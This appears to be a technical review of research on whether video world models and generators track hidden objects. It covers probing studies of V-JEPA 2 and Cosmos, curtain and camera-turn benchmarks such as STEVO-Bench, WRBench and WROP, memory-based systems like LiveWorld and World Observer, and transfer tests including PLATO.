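The encoder results came from a trained classifier and the predictor results from a comparison of distances, so Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's type of classifier to the predictor's output. It found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. But a new classifier, trained on the predictor's output, distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from the controls 99–100% of the time. The output therefore contains some information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball at that place.

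This is less contradictory than it sounds. Ghorbani (2026) explains in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that a network's later stages can't contain more information about an outcome than the inputs it computes them from, but they can make that information easier or harder to extract. What a probe finds therefore depends partly on the probe. V-JEPA 2's output lacks a description of the ball in the right place, which a planner that compares predicted scenes would presumably need.

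The encoder also loses information about hidden objects in videos of real hands. Xie and Alanwar added images of coins to videos of open palms. From the encoder's representation of the hand, a classifier could correctly tell whether a coin was present 75–89% of the time while the palm was open, but only 56–59% of the time once the hand had closed.

### Stationary and carried objects in other models

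Xie and Alanwar adapted the probe to two models that don't predict in a learned latent space. For VideoMAE, they compared the reconstructed pixels with those of each world. The large version kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions kept nothing.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the compressed codes for about the next second of video from the earlier codes. Xie and Alanwar measured how much higher a log-probability it gave to the codes for an opened box with a ball inside than to those for the box without one, then subtracted the same difference for a control. A positive result means the earlier frames made a ball in the box more likely. The averages below are in nats, with 30 scenes per row. When the ball stayed in plain view, the corresponding figure was 153.

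| | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary box, hidden 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary box, hidden 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving box, hidden 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving box, hidden 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

With only the first control, Cosmos would seem to remember a carried ball. The exit control shows that having seen a ball anywhere in the scene is enough to produce that effect. Only the result for the ball in the stationary box passes both controls, so V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both fail on carried objects. Xie and Alanwar ran Cosmos below its training resolution and can't explain the negative values.

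### What further training installs

V-JEPA 2 can quickly learn to predict that a ball hidden in a box is still there. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor of its ViT-H model, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic scenes in which a ball might enter a box that later opened. The predictor usually had to fill in the inside of the opened box. Its score for a ball in a moving box rose from at most 5% to 100% at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, while both controls stayed at 0%.

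The training scenes came from the same renderer as the test scenes, so a perfect score is unsurprising. Over backgrounds from natural video, the score was 85–97%. A more serious concern is that the new belief hardly changes with the evidence. When the last frames showed an empty band where the ball should have been, this predictor still placed a ball in the earlier, hidden part in 65–100% of scenes up to 1.6 seconds. Some belief in the ball would be reasonable, because an empty ending doesn't show when the ball disappeared. But Xie and Alanwar conclude that the training installed a prior, a standing assumption that hidden objects remain, and that an empty reveal doesn't revise it.

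Training on natural video produced different behavior. In one experiment, Xie and Alanwar used a mixture of masks, many of which began partway through a clip and lasted to its end. The resulting predictor updated its estimate when the band turned out to be empty. It continued to represent a stationary ball throughout the test and a moving one for 1.1 seconds, but by 0.8 seconds it mostly placed the moving ball where it had last been visible. In another experiment, they continued training ViT-L's encoder and predictor with masks that covered the same area for the whole clip. This version continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1–1.6 seconds but still lost most stationary ones. V-JEPA 2's original training used the same kind of mask, so something else in the new training must have made the difference, but Xie and Alanwar haven't isolated it.

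### Why a better IntPhys score is weak evidence

Training on containers also raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys pairs from 84.2% to 93.3%. Other training raised it just as much without teaching the model that a ball in a box stays there, so the gain is weak evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence.

Xie and Alanwar trained three further versions on scenes from the same renderer, without asking the predictor to fill in the inside of opened boxes. In one, objects moved normally; in another, nothing moved; and in the third, every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so none could be followed from one frame to the next. They scored IntPhys in two ways, using either two frames of context or the lowest error over several context lengths.

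| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | Ball kept in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | at most 17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Normal motion | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | at most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | at most 30% |
| Random jumps | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | at most 30% |

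Under the two-frame rule, the version trained on random jumps still gained 4.5 points, almost half the largest gain. It had learned nothing from those scenes about how objects persist, so this part of the gain probably comes from adapting to simple rendered images. The version trained on motionless scenes matched the best IntPhys score even though it lost track of most moving balls. Under the other rule, it did no better than the version trained on random jumps. The benchmark's ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule, and neither ranking consistently matches the probe's results.

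The random-jump training might also have reduced the model's surprise when an object jumps in a test video, which would lower its IntPhys score for reasons unrelated to memory. Training on containers did not improve results on the more realistic IntPhys 2.

These comparisons warrant caution. Xie and Alanwar's version of the lowest-error rule doesn't reproduce the scores published by other researchers. They also can't explain why the original ViT-L and ViT-g score only 61% and 54% under the two-frame rule.

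The probe has a similar weakness. The version trained on random jumps kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes, although none of its training objects stayed in place. A high score for a stationary ball on this renderer may therefore come from familiarity with the images or from copying the last view. Xie and Alanwar say that tests on other renderers and real video are needed to distinguish these explanations from learned persistence.

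### Coins in real hands

The closest thing to a real-world test used the videos of hands. Xie and Alanwar placed an artificial coin on an open palm and tested whether the predictor forecast the coin's presence when the hand reopened. In the three cases, the coin stayed in the hand, disappeared 0.8 seconds before the hand closed, or never appeared.

With only the predictor trained, the model predicted a coin in 75% of the events where the coin stayed and in all of those where it had been removed. It had apparently learned the shortcut that any hand that once held a coin still holds one. Training the encoder as well, on all three cases and synthetic containers, corrected this. On new videos, the model predicted a coin in all eight events where it stayed and in none of the others. For two people who were not in the training videos, it predicted a coin in three or all four of the four events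 where it stayed, depending on the training run, and in none of the others.

The samples are tiny, and only three of the eight events and two of the four had a version with the coin removed. On 39 events from a collection of magic tricks, the three cases differed much less, at 56%, about 40% and 26%. The same training also cut accuracy on IntPhys pairs to 27% and 31% in two runs, well below chance.

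All the other probe results for V-JEPA 2 come from one renderer, with one straight path and essentially one type of box. Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-world test on real occlusions. They also have not tested a model with built-in memory, which would show how high the probe can score when a model retains the object.

### Plausibility inside encoders and video generators

Other probing studies have tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes possible from impossible videos. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026) trained a classifier on each layer of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encoders, using labelled IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from near chance to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The pattern was the same for permanence, shape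 and continuity.

This agrees with Xie and Alanwar's finding that V-JEPA 2's encoder contains information its predictor doesn't carry over. It may also partly explain why, because the predictor normally receives the encoder's final output. When Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on individual encoder layers, the predictors that used middle layers did best on the surprise test. But the encoder in these experiments processed complete videos, including the impossible event. A classifier could succeed by detecting that a ball didn't come out from behind a screen, even if the encoder never represented the ball while it was hidden.

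In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied video diffusion models, which generate video by removing random noise step by step. They ran this process backwards on existing videos to recover the internal states that would have produced them. Classifiers trained on these states then judged videos one at a time as possible or impossible. Accuracy for Wan, the best of the three generators, averaged 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, accuracy was only about 55–68% for every model.

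Before a diffusion model processes a video, a separate network compresses it, and the compressed video already contains information about plausibility. Ghorbani calculated how much each region of this kind of compressed video changed from frame to frame, ignoring the direction of the change. A simple classifier given only these amounts picked out the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs. Esmati and colleagues had concluded that the diffusion model itself constructs the information, because their classifier performed at chance on the compressed video, but that classifier couldn't use the information in the form it took there. The diffusion model may still contribute, since Ghorbani's approach reached only about 62% on single videos.

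Ghorbani also tested the broader claim that such models "know more than they show", which comes from the title of Esmati and colleagues' paper. Ghorbani used models that generate human movement as joint positions, so the physics of every output can be calculated exactly. At each step, these models also produce an estimate of the finished movement. A fifth of the way through generation, a simple classifier reading the internal layers predicted the final movement's balance better than one reading this estimate. The advantage disappeared when both readouts were more flexible and equally well tuned. The one clear exception was the speed at which a jumping body would fall. Early in generation, one model's layers contained information about this speed that the estimate lacked, but this advantage faded as generation continued.

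That experiment did not involve hidden objects, but its lesson applies to them. Anyone who claims that a model represents something its output lacks needs to examine the output as carefully as the internal state. Xie and Alanwar partly met this standard by applying the same type of classifier to the encoder and the predictor.

### From decodable to used

Joseph and colleagues went beyond decoding by blocking some of V-JEPA 2's attention, the mechanism that passes information between parts of a video. In the layers where plausibility becomes readable, they blocked attention between patches close together in time. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 52%, about chance, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 34% to 30%. The encoder evidently needs this attention to make plausibility readable, but the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses plausibility to make predictions.

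Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of a generator at a time and measured how much less plausible the resulting videos became. In Wan, which has 30 blocks, classifiers detected plausibility best around block 22, but noise reduced plausibility most around blocks 3–5. The block where a classifier detects information best is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on that information. They measured the plausibility of the videos with one of their own trained classifiers, so the results may reflect that classifier's biases.

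Only one of these studies directly tested whether predictions about hidden objects depend on a particular part of the internal state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, trained small networks of three designs on object positions and velocities rather than video. The networks received eight frames and predicted the next eight. A classifier given their internal states identified with perfect accuracy whether a sequence involved free motion, a collision or an occlusion.

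That perfect score is little evidence of object permanence. Positions and velocities alone don't show that something is about to block the view, so the three kinds of sequence probably had recognisably different paths.

Liu and Chen then removed from the internal state the component that their readout associated with permanence. Errors in predicting the positions of hidden objects rose in all nine combinations of network design and random starting point. But removing a random component of matched size raised the error even more on average, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks' predictions depended on the permanence component more than on other parts of the state. The evidence was clearer for collisions, where removing the component associated with contact harmed predictions more than any of the controls did.

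## Generation tests: hiding part of a scene and then revealing it

Researchers can watch a video generator's predictions directly, without training a classifier or interpreting a surprise score. They have the model start an event, block the view or turn the camera away, and then restore the view. What appears then is the model's prediction of what happened while the scene was hidden. For example, if a curtain falls in front of a burning match, the match should be shorter when the curtain rises.

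### Lost, frozen or up to date

When a hidden object is revealed, a model may show it in the state it should have reached by then, show it exactly as it was when it went out of sight, alter it in some other way, or leave it out. A model that copies its last view will do well with a cup standing on a table, because the cup hasn't changed. That copy would be wrong for a burning match, which keeps burning while hidden. The model has to update the match's state without seeing it, much as a tracker has to update the position of a hidden ball.

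Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, call a failure "lost" when the object never comes back, "frozen" when it comes back unchanged, and "impostor" when it comes back in a plausible but wrong state. They also describe "frame-locked" objects, which stay in the picture even though the camera should have turned away from them. These clips give no evidence about permanence because the object never left the view.

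### Events behind a curtain

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tests. Each test gives a model a starting image and an instruction to start a process and hide it partway through. The processes include butter melting on a stove, a pump inflating a tyre and a silkworm eating a leaf. If the model takes only text and images, the prompt asks for the process to be hidden by a curtain, a piece of cardboard or a light going out. If the model has a steerable camera, the camera turns until the object is out of frame and then turns back.

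Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, judges each clip by answering five yes-or-no questions. Two of them establish whether the clip is a valid test: the process must have started, and the object must have been completely out of sight for a sustained period while the process was under way. The other three concern the result:

- **Progress.** Did the process move forward while it was out of sight? The judge first works out from the starting image what ought to change. Three runs must all agree that it did.
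- **Physics.** Did anything physically impossible happen? A scene in which nothing changes can pass.
- **Coherence.** Does the clip look like one continuous recording, with no object vanishing, jumping or turning into something else?

A clip succeeds only if it passes every check. The table gives the results, in percent, for six of the nine models that Ma and colleagues scored. The first three take text and images, and the last three have a steerable camera.

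| Model | Progress | Physics | Coherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| WAN 2.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| Genie 3 (Google) | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

HY-WorldPlay has the highest coherence score but made no progress on any task. A frozen scene is easy to keep coherent, so a benchmark that measured only consistency would have ranked this model first.

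The low scores could mean that the models can't depict processes such as melting butter, so Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro with nothing blocking the view. The process moved forward in 84.6% of these clips, compared with 17.4% when it was hidden, and overall success was 46.2% compared with 12.4%. In one Veo 3 example, an air mattress with an open valve deflates normally while the lights are on but stops deflating when the prompt has the lights go out.

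This is good evidence that hiding a process disrupts it, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. A hidden process has to advance while it is hidden, whereas the judge can presumably count a change at any point in the clip when the process is visible. The prompt for the hidden version also includes an extra event, which may make it harder to follow. A test in which the curtain falls beside the object, leaving it in view, would separate these effects from the effect of hiding the object.

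Models with a steerable camera mostly froze the scene as soon as the camera moved. When Genie 3 and another model, LingBot-World, did continue an event, they tended not to follow the camera instructions. In one clip, a rocket launches and the camera follows it slightly upwards, although the user keeps telling it to turn right. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data, because much of the footage with elaborate camera movement comes from renderings of static 3D scenes, which could train a model to keep everything else still while the camera moves. They also looked at VMem, a generator with a separate memory module, which reproduced the first view accurately but did not advance the event.

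### Scoring only the objects that return

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) tests many more models. Its benchmark, WRBench, covers 23 models and 9,600 clips. In a typical test, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. The prompt names the event but doesn't describe how the scene should look at the end. Each of the 25 scenes comes with four kinds of event: the object moves, changes in place, does both or does neither.

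Only 2,073 of the clips, about 22%, received a score for the returned object. A clip in which the cat never left the frame doesn't test whether the model remembers hidden cats, and one in which nothing recognisable came back has no cat to score. Lu and colleagues therefore use one vision-language model to decide whether the object left, returned and is identifiable, and a second to score its state. For each question, the second model gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The question scores p if the answer should be yes (is the cat on the bed?) and 1 − p if it should be no (is there a second cat?). The final score is the average, so 0.62 is an average probability, not the share of clips that were right.

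This rule separates camera errors from memory errors, but it handles the clearest failure of permanence poorly. An object that disappears for good only lowers the share of clips with a return, and a camera that never turns lowers it too.

| Model | Main input besides text | Clips with a scorable return | State while in view | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 3D record of the scene | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
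| InSpatio World 14B | Source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | Source video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | Camera controls | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | Camera controls | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | None for the camera | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

Models that receive a recording or a 3D record of the scene bring the object back far more often, because they can replay or re-project what they were given. Models that take camera instructions only as text tend to keep the object in frame, so they can rarely be tested on its return. Hailuo has the best state score of the 23 models while the object is in view, but only one of its sixteen clips showed a return that could be scored.

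Lu and colleagues conclude that current models resume a hidden event where it left off instead of advancing it. The average scores alone don't establish this. For 14 of the 23 models, the score on return is higher than the score in view, although the two scores come from different sets of clips and can't be compared directly. WRBench also has no equivalent of STEVO-Bench's full-view condition, so it gives stronger evidence that the state is often wrong when the event returns to view than that hiding the event caused the error.

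### Image quality, kind of change and scale

Lu and colleagues also report that visual quality is a poor guide to whether an object returns in the right state. Their published scores mostly support this. Across the 23 models, the score for intact, stable images correlates at only about 0.35 with the score for state on return. But models that depict events correctly in view also tend to depict them correctly on return, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.79. Some of these scores are very uncertain. For example, WanX 2.1 Turbo has the highest score for state on return, 0.777, but the object returned in only 1% of its clips.

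Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than moves. Adding a change in place to an event lowered the state score on return by 0.068, while adding a move raised it by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 on events with a move and 0.559 on events with a change in place. A stored record of where surfaces used to be can't contain a fold that happened later. Lu and colleagues suggest that a move gives the model a new target location, with the static room as a reference, while a change in place provides no such reference.

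Part of the difficulty arises before the object leaves the view. Changes in place lowered the score for visible position by 0.114, more than they lowered any score after the object returned. The state scores are better evidence of a problem with hidden events, because their drop while the object was in view was small (0.031) and not statistically significant.

In the tracking tests, by contrast, objects that moved while hidden were the hardest. The two results are compatible because a tracker has to infer from the video where a cone took the ball, while a WRBench prompt already specifies that the cat jumps onto the bed.

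In two pairs of Wan-Fun models, the larger model showed no visible advantage in keeping hidden events up to date. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, Wan-Fun 2.1 brought the object back more often, but its state score fell from 0.657 to 0.621. Wan-Fun 2.2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller fall. These drops are too small to show that scale does harm. Of the about 500 clips per model, only roughly 70 and 90 count toward the two Wan-Fun 2.1 scores, and the extra clips in which the larger model brought the object back may have been harder.

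### Training on hidden objects

The earlier example of marked boxes that swap places comes from WROP, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026. It includes more recent commercial models than STEVO-Bench or WRBench. WROP has 150 small programs, called generators, each of which can render any number of variations of one scenario. Ninety of the scenarios concern permanence, such as balls passing through tunnels, and sixty concern solidity, such as a ball meeting a hole too small for it. Every clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a text description, and has to produce the second half, which contains the decisive event.

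Zhang and colleagues also trained a model of their own, PWM-WROP. They started from Cosmos3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia, and trained it on 1.5 million clips, with the second half of each clip as the target. Twenty people then compared clips from this model and 13 others in pairs, without knowing which model had made which. The results are on the Elo scale familiar from chess, with an average of 1,500:

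| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | 1,724 | 1,629–1,865 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,724 | 1,645–1,838 |
| PWM-WROP | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,650 | 1,554–1,751 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,493 | 1,404–1,573 |
| Grok Imagine (video extend) | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |

PWM-WROP came third overall, and first among the four models that continue a clip from its last frame. Grok Imagine was second in that group, and given the gap between the two, we would expect raters to prefer PWM-WROP about 78% of the time. The other three models at the top instead treat the first half as a reference and generate the whole event from scratch, which gives them more freedom to stage it plausibly. Seven of the remaining models repaint the input frame by frame, so they are badly suited to showing what happens after it ends.

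The test consists of two clips from each of the 150 generators, and PWM-WROP trained on earlier clips from the same generators. The colours, lighting and other details are new, but the model had trained on every scenario thousands of times. None of the other models had trained on clips from these generators. The result shows that a video model can learn to handle new instances of familiar scenarios, but not how it would handle a way of hiding objects that was absent from its training.

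It is also unclear how much of the rating comes from the training, because the comparison doesn't include the original Cosmos3-Nano. PWM-WROP ranked first on the kind of task with the least movement, in which a screen passes in front of stationary objects. It ranked third on both objects passing behind things and containers, and eighth on collisions. These ranks are rough, since each comes from only 36 to 96 comparisons spread over 14 models.

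Individual clips show more clearly what goes wrong. In one scenario, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and half a turn moves that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front and revealed the ball there, while PWM-WROP lifted the right cup. Seedance had kept the ball at the same place in the picture instead of attaching it to the cup. Xie and Alanwar found a similar weakness when they probed other models with a ball in a moving box. Zhang and colleagues chose the six clips they discuss, including this one, from scenarios that strongly affected the ratings, and their own model succeeds in all six.

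### Judges and prompts

Zhang and colleagues used human raters because they consider vision-language models unreliable at the abilities being tested. The surprise tests partly support this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 56% on IntPhys 2. Ma and colleagues reply that a narrow question about one clip is easier to answer than a general one, and they compared Gemini's answers with those of three people on 180 clips. Gemini agreed with a given person 80% of the time on whether the process had advanced, and the people agreed with each other 75% of the time.

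But few hidden processes advanced at all, so a judge that always answered "no" would also agree with people most of the time. A fairer measure averages the judge's accuracy on the clips that a person marked "yes" and on those marked "no", so that guessing scores 0.5. Gemini scored 0.64, and people judging one another scored 0.62. Veo 3's small lead over Sora 2 Pro therefore means little. Poor judging alone is less likely to explain the much larger fall from 84.6% to 17.4%.

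The coherence question also has a flaw. Under its instructions, Gemini should fail a clip if the object's state changes without a visible transition, such as an ice cube that is suddenly fully melted. But the test requires the ice cube to melt behind a curtain, which fits this description. If Gemini applied the rule literally, it failed some correct clips, and the success rates are too low. The progress scores don't have this problem.

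Human ratings have drawbacks too. WROP's raters weighed fidelity to the text, natural motion and object permanence in a single choice, so a high rating could partly reflect natural motion. The ratings also only rank models against each other, so the best model in the table might still get most hidden objects wrong.

A model may also fail because it didn't follow the prompt. Veo 3 hid the object properly in 82% of clips, but CogVideoX 1.5 did so in only 22%. Ma and colleagues write that they excluded clips in which the object stayed visible or the process never began, but the overall success rates of 8.7% and 8.1% probably count such clips as failures. CogVideoX's reported success rate is 0.5%, or about one in 225. If it made one clip per task, about 50 of its clips hid the object, and one success among those 50 would be 2%. Counting badly staged clips as failures could also explain why success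 with the view blocked is 12.4% in the comparison with full view, which is higher than either model's overall rate.

### Does the software throw the state away?

*Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as WRBench attribute failures to the wrong part of the system. A server usually generates video in response to separate requests and discards its working data after each one. This does no harm for a chatbot, because the server can recompute that data from the text. But a video generator also uses random numbers, and it can't recreate the same world without a record of them.

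To test this, Lin saved a model's working data, had the model generate something else, restored the data and let it continue. The continuation was identical, down to the last byte, to that of a model that had never left. This worked for three models that store their state in very different ways:

- Cosmos3-Nano needed only its latest frame and the state of its random-number generator, 1.4 megabytes in all.
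- WorldMem needed a growing bank of compressed past frames and camera positions.
- Matrix-Game 2.0 needed about 1.7 gigabytes of stored attention data.

When Lin restored everything except the correct random-number state, the continuation changed, so the models really were using the saved data.

This is a sound way to return to an earlier moment, but no time passes in the saved scene. A burning match would come back at the length it had when the program saved it, and STEVO-Bench and WRBench count that frozen outcome as a failure. Lin acknowledges this and claims only to return a world unchanged, not to simulate hidden events.

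Other evidence suggests that discarded data is not the main cause. In one of Lin's own experiments, WorldMem's returning views were about as consistent when the server kept only the last frame (0.60) as when it kept the full state (0.58). In STEVO-Bench, the curtain falls and rises within one clip, so a model that generates the whole clip from one prompt can't lose data between requests. To avoid this problem, Choi and colleagues used 77-frame clips, which were short enough to stay entirely in the model's context. The models they compared still lost, froze or wrongly altered objects. Lin's method matters more for a planner that tries several actions from exactly the same starting point.

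### Simulating what the camera can't see

If a generator advances only what is in the picture, one remedy is to keep a second picture running. Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, divide a scene into a static background, which they store as a cloud of 3D points, and a few moving things such as people and animals. The system then works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks for moving things in the frames generated so far.
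2. For each new one, the program places a fixed virtual camera, called a monitor, at the viewpoint from which it was visible.
3. While the main camera looks elsewhere, the monitor keeps generating video of that thing, guided by a text script.
4. The program uses estimated depth to turn this video into moving 3D points.
5. When the main camera returns, the generator draws its view over a projection of the background and the updated points.

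On Duan and colleagues' own benchmark of 100 scenes, with clips of about 16 seconds, LiveWorld's returned scene matched the script in 59.1% of checks on the first return and 54.6% on the second. No other model exceeded 20.1% on the first return or 14.7% on the second. Without the monitors, LiveWorld's score on the first return fell to 18.5%, so the gain comes from continuing the hidden events. In a harder test with two events at once, people judged both successful in 26% of cases.

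However, another model scripts in advance what the dog will do while out of view, and LiveWorld has to depict it. Following a script is useful for making films or games, but it is weak evidence that the generator can work out what would happen. One of the benchmark's measures also compares the returned object's shape and position with the monitor's prediction, which favours LiveWorld over any model without monitors.

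Lu and colleagues included LiveWorld in WRBench, where it lost its advantage. It brought the object back in 39.6% of clips, more often than any other model with the same kind of input. But its state score on return was 0.600, slightly below those of the Wan-Fun models, which have no off-screen state. It also sometimes brought back two copies of the object.

World Observer, a model by Choi and colleagues, keeps the hidden region in view throughout by generating one or more low-resolution panoramic videos, which cover every direction, alongside the ordinary view. The network processes the videos as one sequence and gives frames from the same moment the same position in time. When a car comes back into the ordinary view, the network can use the car's position in the panorama at that moment.

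They scored the results by measurement instead of asking a vision-language model. A program locates each object in 3D before it leaves and after it returns, then compares its displacement with a reference. Higher scores are better in this table, which covers synthetic driving scenes:

| Version | Leaves and returns when it should | Agrees with the true motion | Continues its own earlier motion |
|---|---|---|---|
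| Starting model with camera directions | 0.070 | 0.332 | 0.414 |
| Without a panoramic video | 0.674 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| One panoramic video | 0.580 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| Two panoramic videos | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.457 |

Without the panorama, objects came back fairly often, but as lookalikes in the wrong place. Adding one panorama made their hidden motion considerably more accurate, although they left and returned correctly less often. On real footage, the version with one panorama scored lower on all three measures (0.492, 0.426 and 0.408). World Observer also outperformed most other models that Choi and colleagues tested, but it starts from a complete panorama of the scene, which many of them can't use, so the comparison between its own versions is more informative.

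Both systems make a hidden event visible to a virtual camera. This works when the main camera has looked away, and a second panorama can cover the far side of a wall. It would not help with a ball under a cup, because no camera in the room can see the ball.

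## Transfer tests: objects, speeds and combinations absent from training

A model that has watched thousands of balls roll behind screens may have learned something about objects in general, or only about those balls and screens. Transfer tests try to distinguish the two by changing something between training and testing. Researchers tend to call any such change "unseen" data, but the word covers at least four different things. Suppose the training videos show red balls and blue cubes moving at 10 to 30 cm/s. The test might then show:

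- a new object of familiar appearance, such as another red ball, rolling at 17 cm/s from a new starting point
- a new shape or texture, such as a toy rabbit
- a speed or size outside the training range, such as a red ball at 60 cm/s
- a new combination of familiar parts, such as a red cube

Success on one kind of transfer test is weak evidence of success on the others. Many of the tests in earlier sections use only new objects that look like those in the training data. WROP's is one of them, since its test clips come from the same generators as its training clips.

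### PLATO: familiar shapes in new events

PLATO was an early attempt to show that a model transfers better if it represents objects separately. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind described it in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. PLATO is now mainly of historical interest because it needed true object masks, supplied in a consistent order, to find and track objects.

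An encoder compresses each masked object into a code of 16 numbers, with room for eight objects. A recurrent network (an LSTM) then predicts each object's code in the next frame:

ẑₖ(t+1) = LSTM(zₖ(1), …, zₖ(t), iₖ)

The network also keeps a separate memory for each object. The term iₖ describes how other objects affect object k. A smaller network computes it by comparing the memory of object k with the memory and codes of each object in turn, then combining the results. The network uses the same weights for every object, so what it learns from one ball's motion also applies to the others.

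The training set had 300,000 two-second clips of spheres and box-like shapes rolling, colliding, falling into containers and passing behind a curtain. The test clips showed similar objects in events absent from the training clips. Piloto and colleagues used a surprise test with matched videos, where guessing would score 50%. They compared PLATO, which has eight codes totaling 128 numbers, with a "flat" model that had a single 128-number code for the whole scene.

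| Rule that the impossible events broke | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Objects bounce off in the right direction | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Hidden objects persist | 68% | 51% |
| Hidden objects keep their features | 66% | 49% |

The flat model's two better scores varied widely between training runs. The flat model also differed from PLATO in two ways: it had no separate code for each object, and it received neither the masks nor the tracking. Piloto and colleagues point out that PLATO showed no effect before its recurrent network had been trained, so the masks alone were not enough. But this doesn't show how much of PLATO's lead came from the separate codes and how much from the masks and tracking.

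PLATO's average accuracy was 75% when the part that learns motion trained on only 50,000 clips, or about 28 hours of video. This was no worse than with the full seven days. The encoder, however, had already trained on images from all 300,000 clips.

In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of model when the training videos were more like the test videos. They suggest that separate codes keep a model from fitting accidental details of its training scenes, which would matter most when the test scenes are very different.

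### New shapes: the ADEPT test

Piloto and colleagues tested PLATO, without retraining it, on three of the eight event types in ADEPT, a set of simulated surprise tests that Smith and colleagues released in 2019. ADEPT includes objects absent from PLATO's training data, such as rabbits and bowling pins. Two of the three event types used a rotating plank, like Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment, and PLATO picked out the impossible video in 79% and 97% of pairs. In the third, a ball seemed to pass through a wall behind a screen, and PLATO scored 77%.

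Piloto and colleagues left out the other five types because ADEPT's masks don't keep a consistent order, and they had to reorder the masks by hand for two of the three types they used. Unlike PLATO's own test, ADEPT also doesn't match its possible and impossible videos image by image, so superficial differences between them may have helped PLATO.

The masks also made a new shape much easier to handle, since they gave PLATO the rabbit's outline. PLATO then only had to predict that a rabbit behind a plank would stay there, as a box would. Piloto and colleagues chose not to use unfamiliar shapes that move in familiar ways, such as a chess piece gliding like a ball, in their own test because they considered this a superficial test of generalisation. Still, the ADEPT result shows that PLATO's expectations weren't tied to the shapes in its training videos. That isn't guaranteed in every object-based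 model. In *AXIOM*, for example, a change of colour or shape can affect which rules of motion the agent applies.

### Speeds and sizes outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on much simpler scenes in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. Their simulator produced three kinds of event: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along a curve. They trained diffusion models from scratch on these videos, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29.

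In training, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second, in a world 10 units wide. The out-of-range tests used balls smaller or larger than those in training, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both. A program measured each generated ball's velocity and averaged the differences from the true velocities.

For a ball moving at constant speed, the best-trained large model had an error of 0.012 inside the training range. The program's measurement error on true videos was 0.010, so the model was close to perfect on new balls of familiar size and speed. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, which, if in one direction, would put the ball about 1.2 units from its true position by the end of the clip. The error inside the range would put it 0.03 units away.

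More training data didn't fix the out-of-range errors. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Giving a model the initial state as numbers or text, in addition to the frames, increased its out-of-range errors on collisions, slightly in some cases and greatly in others.

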